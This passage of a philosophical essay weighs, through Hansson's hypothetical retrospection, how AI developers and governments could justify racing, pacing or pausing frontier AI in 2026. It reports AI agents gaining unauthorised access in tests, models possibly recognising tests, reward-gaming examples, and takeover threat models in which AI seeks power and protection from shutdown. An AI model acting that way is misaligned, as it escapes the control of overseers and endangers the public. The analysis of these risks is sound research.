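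The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel in 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (runaway recursive self-improvement) produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will influence the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it leads to superintelligence. They want institutional reform, and think that society's ability to withstand shocks is the most neglected defence.

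These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different events. Christiano writes about a takeover, Erdil about an intelligence explosion, and Kapoor and his co-authors mainly about AI's effects on society, so averaging their forecasts would make no sense. Suppose someone accepts Erdil's 20% and guesses that one such explosion in ten would end in a takeover. They would then put the chance of a takeover by this route before 2029 at 2%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the example shows that a person can reject Christiano's forecast and still face a risk that no government would accept from a power station.

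Some researchers would reject any such calculation. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold but poorly supported claims, including speculative probabilities, and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They searched for papers in September 2024, so their sample cannot include studies of the 2026 incidents, and they left out technical reports and essays, where much of the argument takes place. Their complaint about unsupported probabilities still applies to much of the present debate, but a phrase such as "a high risk" could mean 15% or 80%.

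### What nobody has measured

The value of a slowdown depends on safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger of later models. Nobody has measured safety productivity in units of risk. When Amodei argued for an extra year or two, he did not say how much the extra time would lower the risk or how anyone could tell.

Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests before and after safety work. Suppose a year of research brought the British result down from 9 runs in 43 to none. That would be encouraging, but a model that misbehaves in 6% of runs would still have about a 7% chance of getting through 43 independent runs without misbehaving (0.94^43 ≈ 0.07). To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs with no misbehavior.

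Even 30,000 clean runs would only measure how the model behaves in tests. Anthropic's risk report lists several ways the company could be wrong, including that its models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A fall in test incidents could therefore mean that the models have become safer or that they have become better at recognising tests.

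How developers would use the time is also unclear. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, according to Bot Mutiny. The size of the American lead over China, which affects how long the United States could safely wait, is uncertain too.

### Justified belief under disagreement

When experts disagree this much, a decision-maker can't justify acting on a single forecast just because an expert made it. A company could find a respectable researcher to support almost any pace of development. If things went wrong, it would have to explain to the people it harmed why it had trusted that researcher over the others, and they would not accept its wish to release the model as a good reason.

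It seems more defensible to look for beliefs that the disagreement does not undermine. The evidence justifies believing that agents sometimes break their instructions, that capabilities are growing quickly, and that the current assurance of low risk depends heavily on limits that may not last. It does not justify near-certainty about whether a takeover will happen by 2029. Several policies are compatible with these beliefs, though ignoring the problem is not, and Hansson expects this kind of moral leeway under uncertainty.

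In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to assess whether a decision-maker understands the evidence. They worry that hurried companies will produce safety documents, some written by AI, that look coherent but that nobody really understands. Under their proposal, the decision-maker must show that they understand the system in its setting, the argument that it is safe, the decision, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. They should be able to explain each of these, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker also records what they do not understand and whether it matters.

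The researchers tried the scheme on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They have not yet given their proposed tests of understanding to real decision-makers. But the record they want is close to what hypothetical retrospection requires, because it documents what someone knew before anyone learns how the decision turned out.

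For a decision about the pace of AI, such a record should cover what could happen if the decision-maker underestimates the danger (an AI takeover) or overestimates it (delayed cures or a rival's lead). Barrett and colleagues observe that engineers need vastly more evidence to establish the reliability expected in aviation than to establish everyday reliability. By that standard, a case for safety that would be adequate for an ordinary software update is far too weak for a model that might escape control.

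### When ignorance is an excuse

A person is to blame for their ignorance when they had reason to suspect a problem and could reasonably have investigated it. How much their ignorance matters also depends on whether the findings could have changed their decision.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how hard it can be to separate excusable ignorance from inexcusable ignorance. The company first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, only in August, after gathering those records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing further of similar severity. Anthropic could reasonably excuse not knowing about the fourth case before August, because it had searched and overlooked some records. A company that never searched, or that refused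 an outside evaluator who might have prompted a second look, would have a much worse excuse.

A lack of time or access can excuse an individual more easily than an institution. A member of the public cannot read Anthropic's redacted evidence, but a government can pass a law that lets inspectors read it. If the government never tries, it is partly responsible for not knowing what the evidence contains.

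Some ignorance is unavoidable, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Amodei uses this point to explain why a slowdown made little sense in 2023. He writes that studying alignment in the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight. If he is right, developers had a fair excuse for neglecting such research in 2023 that they no longer have in 2026. Developers could also use his comparison to justify building each new model, since researchers will always be able to learn something from it that they couldn't learn from the last one. A developer who makes that argument has to show that it has learned what it reasonably can from its existing models.

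### Warnings on the record

The warnings are now public and detailed. In September, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. The same month, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the claim. On 30 September, METR's president testified to a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing whose title began with "Rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

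After a takeover, then, no leading developer or major government could credibly say "we could not have known" on the grounds that nobody had thought of the danger. It might still say that it had good reason to consider the danger remote, since a warning is not proof and people have warned of many disasters that never happened. But given the warnings, it would have to explain why it had believed, before the takeover, that they were mistaken or that the precautions would do more harm than good.

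Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. But AI stocks fell after he and his rivals called for a slowdown, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Their warning threatened to cost them a great deal of money, so people have less reason to dismiss it as marketing.

Someone who chooses a pause is in the same position. Amodei has also written that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If a pause delayed those cures or let an authoritarian rival take the lead, the people who chose it could not claim that the harm was unforeseeable. They would need to be able to justify the pause to the patients and to the citizens living under the rival's rule.

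## Futures in which AI takes control

A takeover is a difficult future to look back from because the people who chose the pace of development could be dead, or alive but unable to reflect. Hansson says in a footnote that when the chooser is "no longer present as a capable reasoner", a hypothetical evaluator with the same moral standards can take their place.

He calls the evaluator a heuristic device and treats it as an exception to the method's rule that people should imagine only realistic situations. He thinks realism makes moral reflection more serious. A judge who reviews a decision after everyone it affected has died is hardly realistic, so the exercise loses some of its force here, but the absence of survivors to object doesn't make a takeover acceptable.

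The evaluator applies the values that the chooser held when choosing, so it would not matter whether the AI systems that took over approved of the result. A drawback of this rule is that a callous chooser's decision would be judged by the same callous values.

### How it might have happened

Hansson's method judges events as well as outcomes, so the evaluator has to know how the takeover happened. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the usual account. AI systems might seek power because resources and protection from shutdown are useful for almost any goal. They might get power by being far more capable than people, by being very numerous (software is easy to copy), or because people hand it to them, as when an army lets AI control its drones. The systems could then conflict with humans over resources.

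AI could take control without anyone intending it, because even well-meaning designers can get behaviour they don't want. One AI system learned to steer a boat in circles in a racing video game because its designers had rewarded it for points rather than for winning. Another learned to collect shields against monsters and kept collecting them in places without monsters.

Bales and colleagues give three reasons why developers might deploy dangerous systems, and an evaluator would not blame developers equally for each. First, some people might ignore the evidence of danger, which is very hard to excuse. Second, competition might leave too little time for safety work, which is an excuse only if the developer could not have avoided competing. Third, a system might appear safe until its release. A developer deceived in this way has the best excuse, but it is weaker in 2026 than it once was, because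 Anthropic's risk report mentions that models may recognise tests.

They also note that experts agree very little about how likely a catastrophe is, and that the arguments are meant to show that one is plausible, not to prove that it will happen. One objection is that training and human intentions constrain the goals of real systems, so we may learn little about those systems from what would be useful for almost any goal. Still, a takeover only needs to be plausible to belong among the futures a chooser examines. Its probability then affects how much the chooser is to blame.

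### "Others would have built it anyway"

Someone who accelerated or continued development might tell the evaluator that restraint would have made no difference to the people harmed, because a rival would have built an equally dangerous system at about the same time anyway.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning behind this defence before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They describe the race to build it as a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, where the first number in each cell is yours and the second is your rival's:

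| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

You do better by racing, whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. Only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter, not their size.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that each side can influence what the other does. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to race if you race, but only 20% likely to race if you hold back. If we treat the payoffs as real quantities for illustration, racing is worth 2.2 on average and holding back 2.4. If the rival is 90% likely to race either way, holding back is worth only 0.3. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the defence of racing depends on the claim that restraint would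 not have changed the rival's decision.

The table also leaves out the danger of an AI takeover. A lone racer gets a 4 only if it keeps control of what it builds. If racing is dangerous enough to push that 4 below 3, a developer does better by holding back whenever its rival does. The problem is then mostly whether each can trust the other to hold back, and inspections could help with that. After the public warnings of 2026, a developer could not assume that whoever won the race would stay in control.

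The claim that racing made no difference is true only if a rival would have caused the same catastrophe soon afterwards. If the rival would have taken two more years, then because of racing everyone lost two years of life and safety researchers lost two years of work.

Another problem is that every racer can use this defence at once. OpenAI can point to Anthropic, Anthropic can point to OpenAI, and the American and Chinese governments can point to each other. Each is right that the others are racing, but its own racing is part of the reason they do. If the evaluator excuses all of them, nobody is responsible for a race they created together.

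The political scientist Dave Karpf also rejects the premise that the race had to happen. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable for companies. A government therefore has less justification than a company for calling the race unavoidable.

Even at its best, the defence only covers keeping up with rivals. A developer that accelerated to pull further ahead did more than competition required, so after a takeover, accelerating is harder to defend than continuing.

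### The careful developer

Amodei's reason for founding Anthropic is more ambitious. He doesn't just think that staying out of the race would have been useless. He believes that a careful company at the front lowers the total risk. His argument has four steps:

1. Many actors can build powerful AI, so it will probably arrive whether or not one careful company takes part.
2. The danger depends heavily on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.
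3. A careful company makes its own models safer and also gets its competitors to behave better.
4. These gains are larger than the harm the company does by speeding up the field.

Amodei calls the effect on competitors a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Other companies can also adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. He insists this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

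The fourth step is the hardest to support. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy on balance, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. But counting the safety practices that competitors copied is much easier than estimating how much sooner they reached dangerous capabilities because they were chasing Anthropic.

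Karpf points out that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is winning the race whose dangers Amodei describes. Anthropic has also boasted of a possible market of $30 trillion. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic alone judge whether its participation makes the world safer, because it stands to gain enormously if the answer is yes. It doesn't prove that Amodei is wrong or insincere.

Other founders can reason as Amodei did. If three groups each enter the race because they trust themselves more than the existing companies, at most one of the three can be the most careful, but the field has three more competitors and everyone has less time.

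If one of Anthropic's own models took over, the company would have to admit in hindsight that its precautions had failed, though it might still have had good reasons to trust them. If a rival's model took over, Anthropic would have to explain why it had believed that it was slowing the rival down or making it safer. In either case, Anthropic's choices would be much easier to defend if it had been truly willing to stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This promise would mean much more if the company said in advance what evidence would persuade it and could find that evidence. METR's reviewers were not sure that Anthropic could find it.

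### "We thought the risk was small"

Under Hansson's rules, a developer with excellent grounds for thinking a takeover nearly impossible would deserve little blame if one happened. The leading companies would struggle to use this defence. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei warned in January of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage without quick and sensible intervention. In November he wrote that people could make the risks very small with the right choices, but this doesn't mean the risks are very small in the race as it stands. Altman and Musk have supported a slowdown, so they would also find it awkward to say that they saw no serious danger.

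A sincere sceptic could do better, but would still have to show that the risk was small enough. If a takeover killed all 8 billion people, a 1 in 1,000 chance of takeover would mean 8 million expected deaths. Hansson's standard would, if anything, be stricter than this calculation.

Small risks also add up. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, a catastrophe could happen at many stages of AI development, including long after the first AGI. If each of 20 generations of models independently carried a 1% risk of takeover, the total risk would be about 18% (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18). A developer that assessed each release separately could correctly call every risk small and still be part of a very dangerous project.

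President Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Hansson lets someone looking back from one future appeal to other possible futures, so even after a takeover the US government could say that it had been guarding against Chinese dominance. It would have to show that this danger was serious enough to justify the risk of a takeover, and that a less dangerous policy would not have worked.

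### Takeovers after a slowdown or a pause

A company that paced its work would have to explain to the evaluator why it had not stopped. It might reply that it could not stop its rivals and that slowing down gave safety researchers more time. This is a decent defence if the delay was long enough to matter, which Häggström doubts in the case of Anthropic's 14-day waits. A company that did no more than wait that briefly would be hard to tell apart from one that simply continued.

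After a unilateral pause, the AI that takes control might come from a competitor that never stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate among forecasters, activists and others concerned about the long-term future over whether to pause AI. One objection was that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one would hold back only them. Nora Belrose, a participant, predicted that the least cautious researchers would leave for laboratories in countries that had not paused, and that illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad.

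If that happened, the company that paused could say that it had not created the danger. Hansson's right against risk protects people from the actions of others, and the company had stopped the actions that endangered them. But if it could foresee that a reckless competitor would take the lead, it should also have published the evidence that alarmed it, pressed for a law that would stop everyone, and continued safety research on the models it already had.

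Because it made those efforts, the company that paused has a better defence than a racer who says that others would have built the AI anyway. There would have been no race if every developer had reasoned as that company did, whereas the racer's reasoning guarantees a race when every developer follows it.

A coordinated pause removes most competitors, but a secret project could still cause a takeover, and so could an open one after the pause ended. Most participants in the 2023 debate expected any pause to be temporary. Chips and training methods keep improving, so eventually someone might be able to train a dangerous model on a laptop. Astral Codex Ten reports an experiment with a forecasting tool that put the arrival of radically transformative AI in 2040. Even drastic limits on computing power didn't delay that date beyond 2070. If a takeover followed a pause, the evaluator would therefore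 want to know what people had done with the extra time.

### Could a pause make the danger worse?

Some critics argued in 2023 that a pause could itself make AI more dangerous. AI improves partly through better methods and partly through faster, cheaper chips, and a pause in training large models would not stop chips from improving. When the pause ended, companies would rush to use the computing power that had built up, which participants in the debate called a "compute overhang". Capability would then jump instead of rising in smaller steps that give researchers a chance to find and fix problems in weaker models.

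The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, a six-month pause increases it by about 19%, while a five-year pause multiplies it by almost six. So the argument is fairly weak against the six-month pause the open letter requested, but much stronger against a long pause. Companies could also stockpile chips during a pause, which would make the jump bigger.

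The argument is stronger in one respect in 2026, because AI now does part of the research. If a pause banned only new training runs, existing models could keep helping researchers improve their methods. The companies would then resume training with better methods as well as better chips. To prevent this, a pause would have to limit some research too, which is harder for inspectors to check than a large training run.

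On the other hand, a pause would be more useful now than in 2023. Some people then favoured what Astral Codex Ten calls a "surgical pause". Developers would continue until just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and then pause for slightly less time than their lead over their rivals. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for just under two years. The plan's weakness is that nobody knows exactly when that moment will come or how long the lead is. But AI agents that attack outside companies are much better material for safety research than anything available in 2023.

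The risk of a jump is mainly a reason to plan how a pause will end. Governments could limit the size of the first new models and raise the limit in stages. Belrose doubted this would be easy, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and politicians would want to lift the pause quickly. But a coalition that paused without such a plan could not tell the evaluator that the jump had come as a surprise. A speed limit like Amodei's avoids most of the problem, since development never stops and less of a backlog builds up.

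### Did the people at risk agree to it?

Excuses about rivals and probabilities don't settle whether anyone was entitled to endanger everyone else. But Decker notes in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people constantly endanger one another. Even a person who stops to chat may pass on the flu.

Hansson's exception for mutually beneficial risk-taking covers such everyday dangers, but it doesn't fit racing to build frontier AI well. Drivers accept risks from each other in exchange for being allowed to impose similar ones. A farmer in Kenya has no influence over OpenAI and isn't allowed to impose similar risks on its staff in return. The farmer might benefit greatly from new medicines. Under Hansson's standard, that could justify some risk even without a vote, but only if the medicines could be expected to reach people like the farmer.

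Racing also has to be judged against the alternative, because Hansson compares whole courses of action, each with its own pattern of risks and benefits. He points out that in any realistic world where other people may not drive near me, I may not drive near them either, so I can't have the benefit of driving without the danger from other drivers. With AI, the benefit and the danger may be separable. If slower development would have brought most of the same medicines with a much smaller chance of a takeover, then getting those medicines did not require the extra danger from racing.

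The philosopher Klaus Steigleder doubts that such exchanges can justify even driving, since some pedestrians and cyclists never drive, and it is hard to tell whether the different risks people impose on each other balance out. In *Risk and Rights* (2012), he prefers to say that careful drivers can control the danger well enough. After the incidents of 2026, developers can't say the same of frontier AI. Steigleder also holds that nobody may, without a sufficient reason, impose on others a risk that could harm a great many people.

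One sufficient reason is consent, which for Steigleder must be direct, explicit, informed and voluntary. A surgeon may perform a very dangerous operation on a patient who agrees to it because they would otherwise die. (Nick Bostrom has compared developing advanced AI to such an operation.) But an employer may not expose workers to dangerous chemicals just because the workers would rather accept the risk than lose their jobs. The surgeon did not cause the patient's illness, while the employer could have made the work safer. A developer that asks the public to accept a dangerous model because a worse one is coming is more like the employer if its own racing helped bring the worse one closer.

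Steigleder also allows a society to impose serious risks without everyone's consent if that is the only way to prevent greater ones. Everyone affected must then end up with better protection of their rights, and the community must help those who are actually harmed. Racing would fail the first condition if a safer policy would have prevented the greater danger. It could hardly meet the requirement to help those harmed, because after a takeover there might be no community left to help them.

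He advises leaning towards too much protection against catastrophic risks, unless the protective measures could themselves cause a catastrophe. This favours a pause over a race, but not a pause that governments would enforce by bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons.

### Why polls are not consent

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

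Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked what AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

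Hansson thinks it is a warning sign when someone exposes others to a risk that most people would not take themselves. The polls come close to showing that racing imposes such a risk, but nobody asked respondents what chance of a takeover they would accept in return for which benefits. The polls do make it very hard for a racing company to claim that the public had tacitly agreed to its pace.

Even if the numbers were reversed and 64% wanted AI to develop faster, that would not be consent, because a majority can't agree to a deadly risk on behalf of the people who object to it. Few respondents could have been well informed either, since even specialists outside Anthropic have not seen the evidence that METR found most important.

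People's answers also depend on when and how pollsters ask. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This seems to conflict slightly with the 30% in the Quinnipiac poll who would stop, but the Quinnipiac option was to stop only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. Consent that depended on such differences in wording would have little value.

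For the same reasons, polls can't authorise a pause on behalf of patients who would rather take their chances with faster development. Nobody can get the direct consent of 8 billion people to any AI policy. An elected government can at least decide openly, listen to objections and answer to its voters afterwards, which gives it a better claim than a company to set the pace. But most of the people a takeover would harm live outside the United States. They can't vote there, and neither AP-NORC nor Quinnipiac polled them.

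## Futures in which a rival dominates

If a rival dominates, humans still control AI, but nobody can refuse the demands of the state or developer that owns the best systems. Most people are still alive, and many want to know how it happened. Unlike after most AI takeovers, the people who chose the pace of development may well be there to answer them.

### How bad it would be, and for how long

Anthropic's essay *2028* describes two ways the contest between the United States and China could go. In one, China catches up or overtakes the United States, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, and the best models allow automated repression on a large scale. Dictators have always depended on police officers, soldiers and informers, who can refuse orders or change sides. A government that could replace most of them with software would be much harder to overthrow.

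In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing wins, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). If he is right, a rival's victory would be nearly as final as a takeover. There is some reason to doubt this, since the Soviet Union ended the US monopoly on nuclear weapons four years after it began in 1945. Software is easier to copy than a bomb, which helps whoever is behind. But a country with far better AI might use it to sabotage its competitors before they caught up. Nobody can justifiably be certain either way, so someone choosing in 2026 should treat a rival's victory as a grave harm that might be permanent.

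### The rival as seen from Washington and Beijing

To a Chinese official, the dangerous rival is the United States. American developers have the best models, so the official should expect an American victory unless something changes, and can make every argument for racing that American officials make. If the fear of being dominated justifies racing for one country, it does so for the other, unless there is a relevant difference between them.

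An American official might say the difference is democracy, since voters can remove a government that abuses its power. Hansson lets each chooser apply their own moral values, so the American does not have to accept the Chinese official's judgment. But the argument from democracy is less convincing outside the United States. A farmer in Kenya cannot vote in either country, and would care more about what the winner did with its power than how it chose its leaders.

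If OpenAI paused and its American rival Anthropic took its customers, OpenAI's shareholders could complain, but lost revenue wouldn't make the pause morally wrong. The public would have a complaint only if OpenAI could have foreseen that the company that pulled ahead would be more reckless or abuse its position.

### "You handed them the lead"

After a Chinese victory, an American government that had paused alone would have to answer this charge. One possible defence is that the United States was far enough ahead to risk a delay.

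The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that Chinese models are roughly where American ones were four to eight months ago. Yet the group, which forecasts AI development, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It would take longer than the current gap because much of China's progress comes from using American discoveries and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and a halt would leave less and less to copy.

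Other measurements of the lead vary. On an index of capabilities compiled by Epoch AI, a research group, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that the performance gap has effectively closed. Both findings can be true, because a small gap in test scores can take months to close. But a government that planned a pause on the assumption that it had a year's lead would be relying on a more optimistic estimate.

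The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how a lead of six months can turn into a year. Suppose the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability *a* each month, and copying closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap *G*. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

A follower copies quickly while the gap is wide and more slowly as it narrows, so the last stretch depends on its own research. For a follower six months behind to take twelve months to catch up, copying must supply about 80% of its progress at the moment the leader stops. For the same twelve-month catch-up, the share is 94% if the follower is four months behind and 58% if it is eight months behind. Gan infers these shares from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so they can't confirm those estimates. If China relied on its own research alone, it would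 close a six-month gap in only six months.

So the lead gives a government a reasonable defence of a short pause, provided it watched Chinese progress closely and was ready to restart. The AI Futures Project recommends this kind of flexibility. An open-ended pause that continued while China drew level would be very hard to defend from this future. (Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the year as a fixed limit on delay.)

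The government would also have to show that the delay had some benefit. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, and 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research. These figures assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other's project. If the follower's project instead runs to completion, the chance is 99% with racing and 94% with the pause. The exact percentages mean little, because the scenario assumes a 75% risk at full speed. But they show that a pause by the leader achieves little if a dangerous rival project continues.

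Pacing at home could backfire. The AI Futures Project wants the greatest slowdown late in development, when models are most dangerous and most useful for safety research. But Gan finds that a monthly limit on risk, which slows the leader late, lets the follower catch up at a high level of capability and raises the chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 97%. Limiting capability research to 5% of computing power throughout development, with 25% for safety, lowers the chance to 41%. A government would therefore have to defend its method of slowing down as well as the decision itself.

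A leader that loses its lead may also regain it. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats throughout a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader. The old leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody left to copy once it is ahead. But the follower might have done a lot of damage while it was ahead.

### Would the rival have held back too?

A government that paused might also say it expected China to slow down, because an AI takeover would be as bad for China as for anyone else. Several models of AI races help show when that expectation is reasonable.

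In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides once how careful to be. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the most capability after subtracting its precautions wins. Competition pushes teams to take fewer precautions. More teams and more hostility between them raise the danger, and so does more information about everyone's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much safety it must give up to get ahead. In the model, a disaster can't be worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which makes racing look more attractive than it would to someone who thinks extinction is worse.

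*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer a catastrophe. A state that wins after pausing does so safely. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. C is the harm from losing control, measured on the same scale.

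The model also includes σ, which the researchers describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas somebody always wins, so σ measures how much luck, rather than capability, decides the winner. When σ is larger, the extra speed from racing has less effect on who wins.

For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | C at which a mutual pause becomes stable | C at which a state should pause even if its rival races |
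|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, little luck (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the number in the middle column, both states race. Between the two numbers, they either both race or both pause, depending on whether they trust each other. Above the number in the last column, both pause. A smaller prize or more uncertainty about who will win therefore makes it easier for two selfish states to pause.

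When one state is ahead, the model can also lead to a rival's dominance. Suppose the winner takes all, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause and the follower does best to race. The pause raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader accepts this because racing would add to the risk of a catastrophe that it fears more than defeat. A leader with good grounds for this view could still defend its choice while admitting that it had improved its rival's chances.

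Two of the paper's seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model's assumptions favor pausing in one important way, since a state that pauses removes its own risk completely and can still win. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including that each state chooses only once and acts like a single person.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two competitors who can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety improves at a fixed rate, slower than the competitors' top speed. If the more advanced competitor gets ahead of what is safe, both risk a disaster that ends their profits forever. The competitors race when this risk is low. When it is high, pacing is stable but racing forever is not. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Faster safety progress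 and more patience favour pacing.

Suppose both competitors' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they keep to the safe speed. In the simplest version of the model, with a constant risk above the safe level, both would earn more by pacing together than by racing together when the risk from racing exceeded 5% a year. Each might still be tempted to race alone, especially if it could hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when competitors see each other's new capabilities only after a delay.

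They wrote about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. However, no competitor in their model conquers another. One that falls behind earns less and can catch up later, whereas Bessent fears a defeat with no second chance. Someone who shares his view of the prize won't find their model very reassuring, and there is less reason to race if that view is doubtful.

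A government cannot use any of these models to determine which situation it is in. But the models show that a government that raced must have believed that the prize for winning was very large, that losing control would not be much worse than losing the race, or that the rival could not be trusted to stop. It would need evidence for whichever belief it relied on.

### Racing and losing

A government that raced and lost would have a good defence if it had done everything it could to protect its lead. But speed is only one way to do that, and it can also help the rival.

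According to the AI Futures Project, American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign state's hackers. If they race to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. A country that developed AI more slowly but improved its security quickly could end up with a larger lead at the level of capability that matters most. Better American models also give Chinese companies better material for distillation.

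Gan compares several ways to protect a lead. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, lengthens it to 13.5. Gan leaves out what these measures would cost and whether they would work. Still, a government that raced without seriously trying to prevent theft would struggle to explain why it chose the more dangerous way to stay ahead.

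The losing scenario in Anthropic's essay illustrates a similar point. China catches up even though nobody pauses, because American policymakers fail to close loopholes that give it access to computing power. Anthropic sells AI and has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but the scenario is plausible enough that a government could not assume speed is enough to stay ahead.

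A company whose model was stolen would find its conduct harder to defend than one that was overtaken. It would have built the system its rival used, and it could not plead ignorance, because people had warned about its security for years. In this future, a company that continued at the competitive pace but protected its models well would have less to answer for than one that accelerated with poor security.

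### Was an agreement available?

The best way to avoid giving a rival the lead is for both sides to stop development. A government that raced or paused alone would have to show that it had proposed a joint pause to its rival.

American leaders have mostly talked about winning. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for the United States in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). He also rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, but wanted independent auditors and more transparency from developers. In China, the computer scientist Gao Wen and other advisers have also rejected a slowdown.

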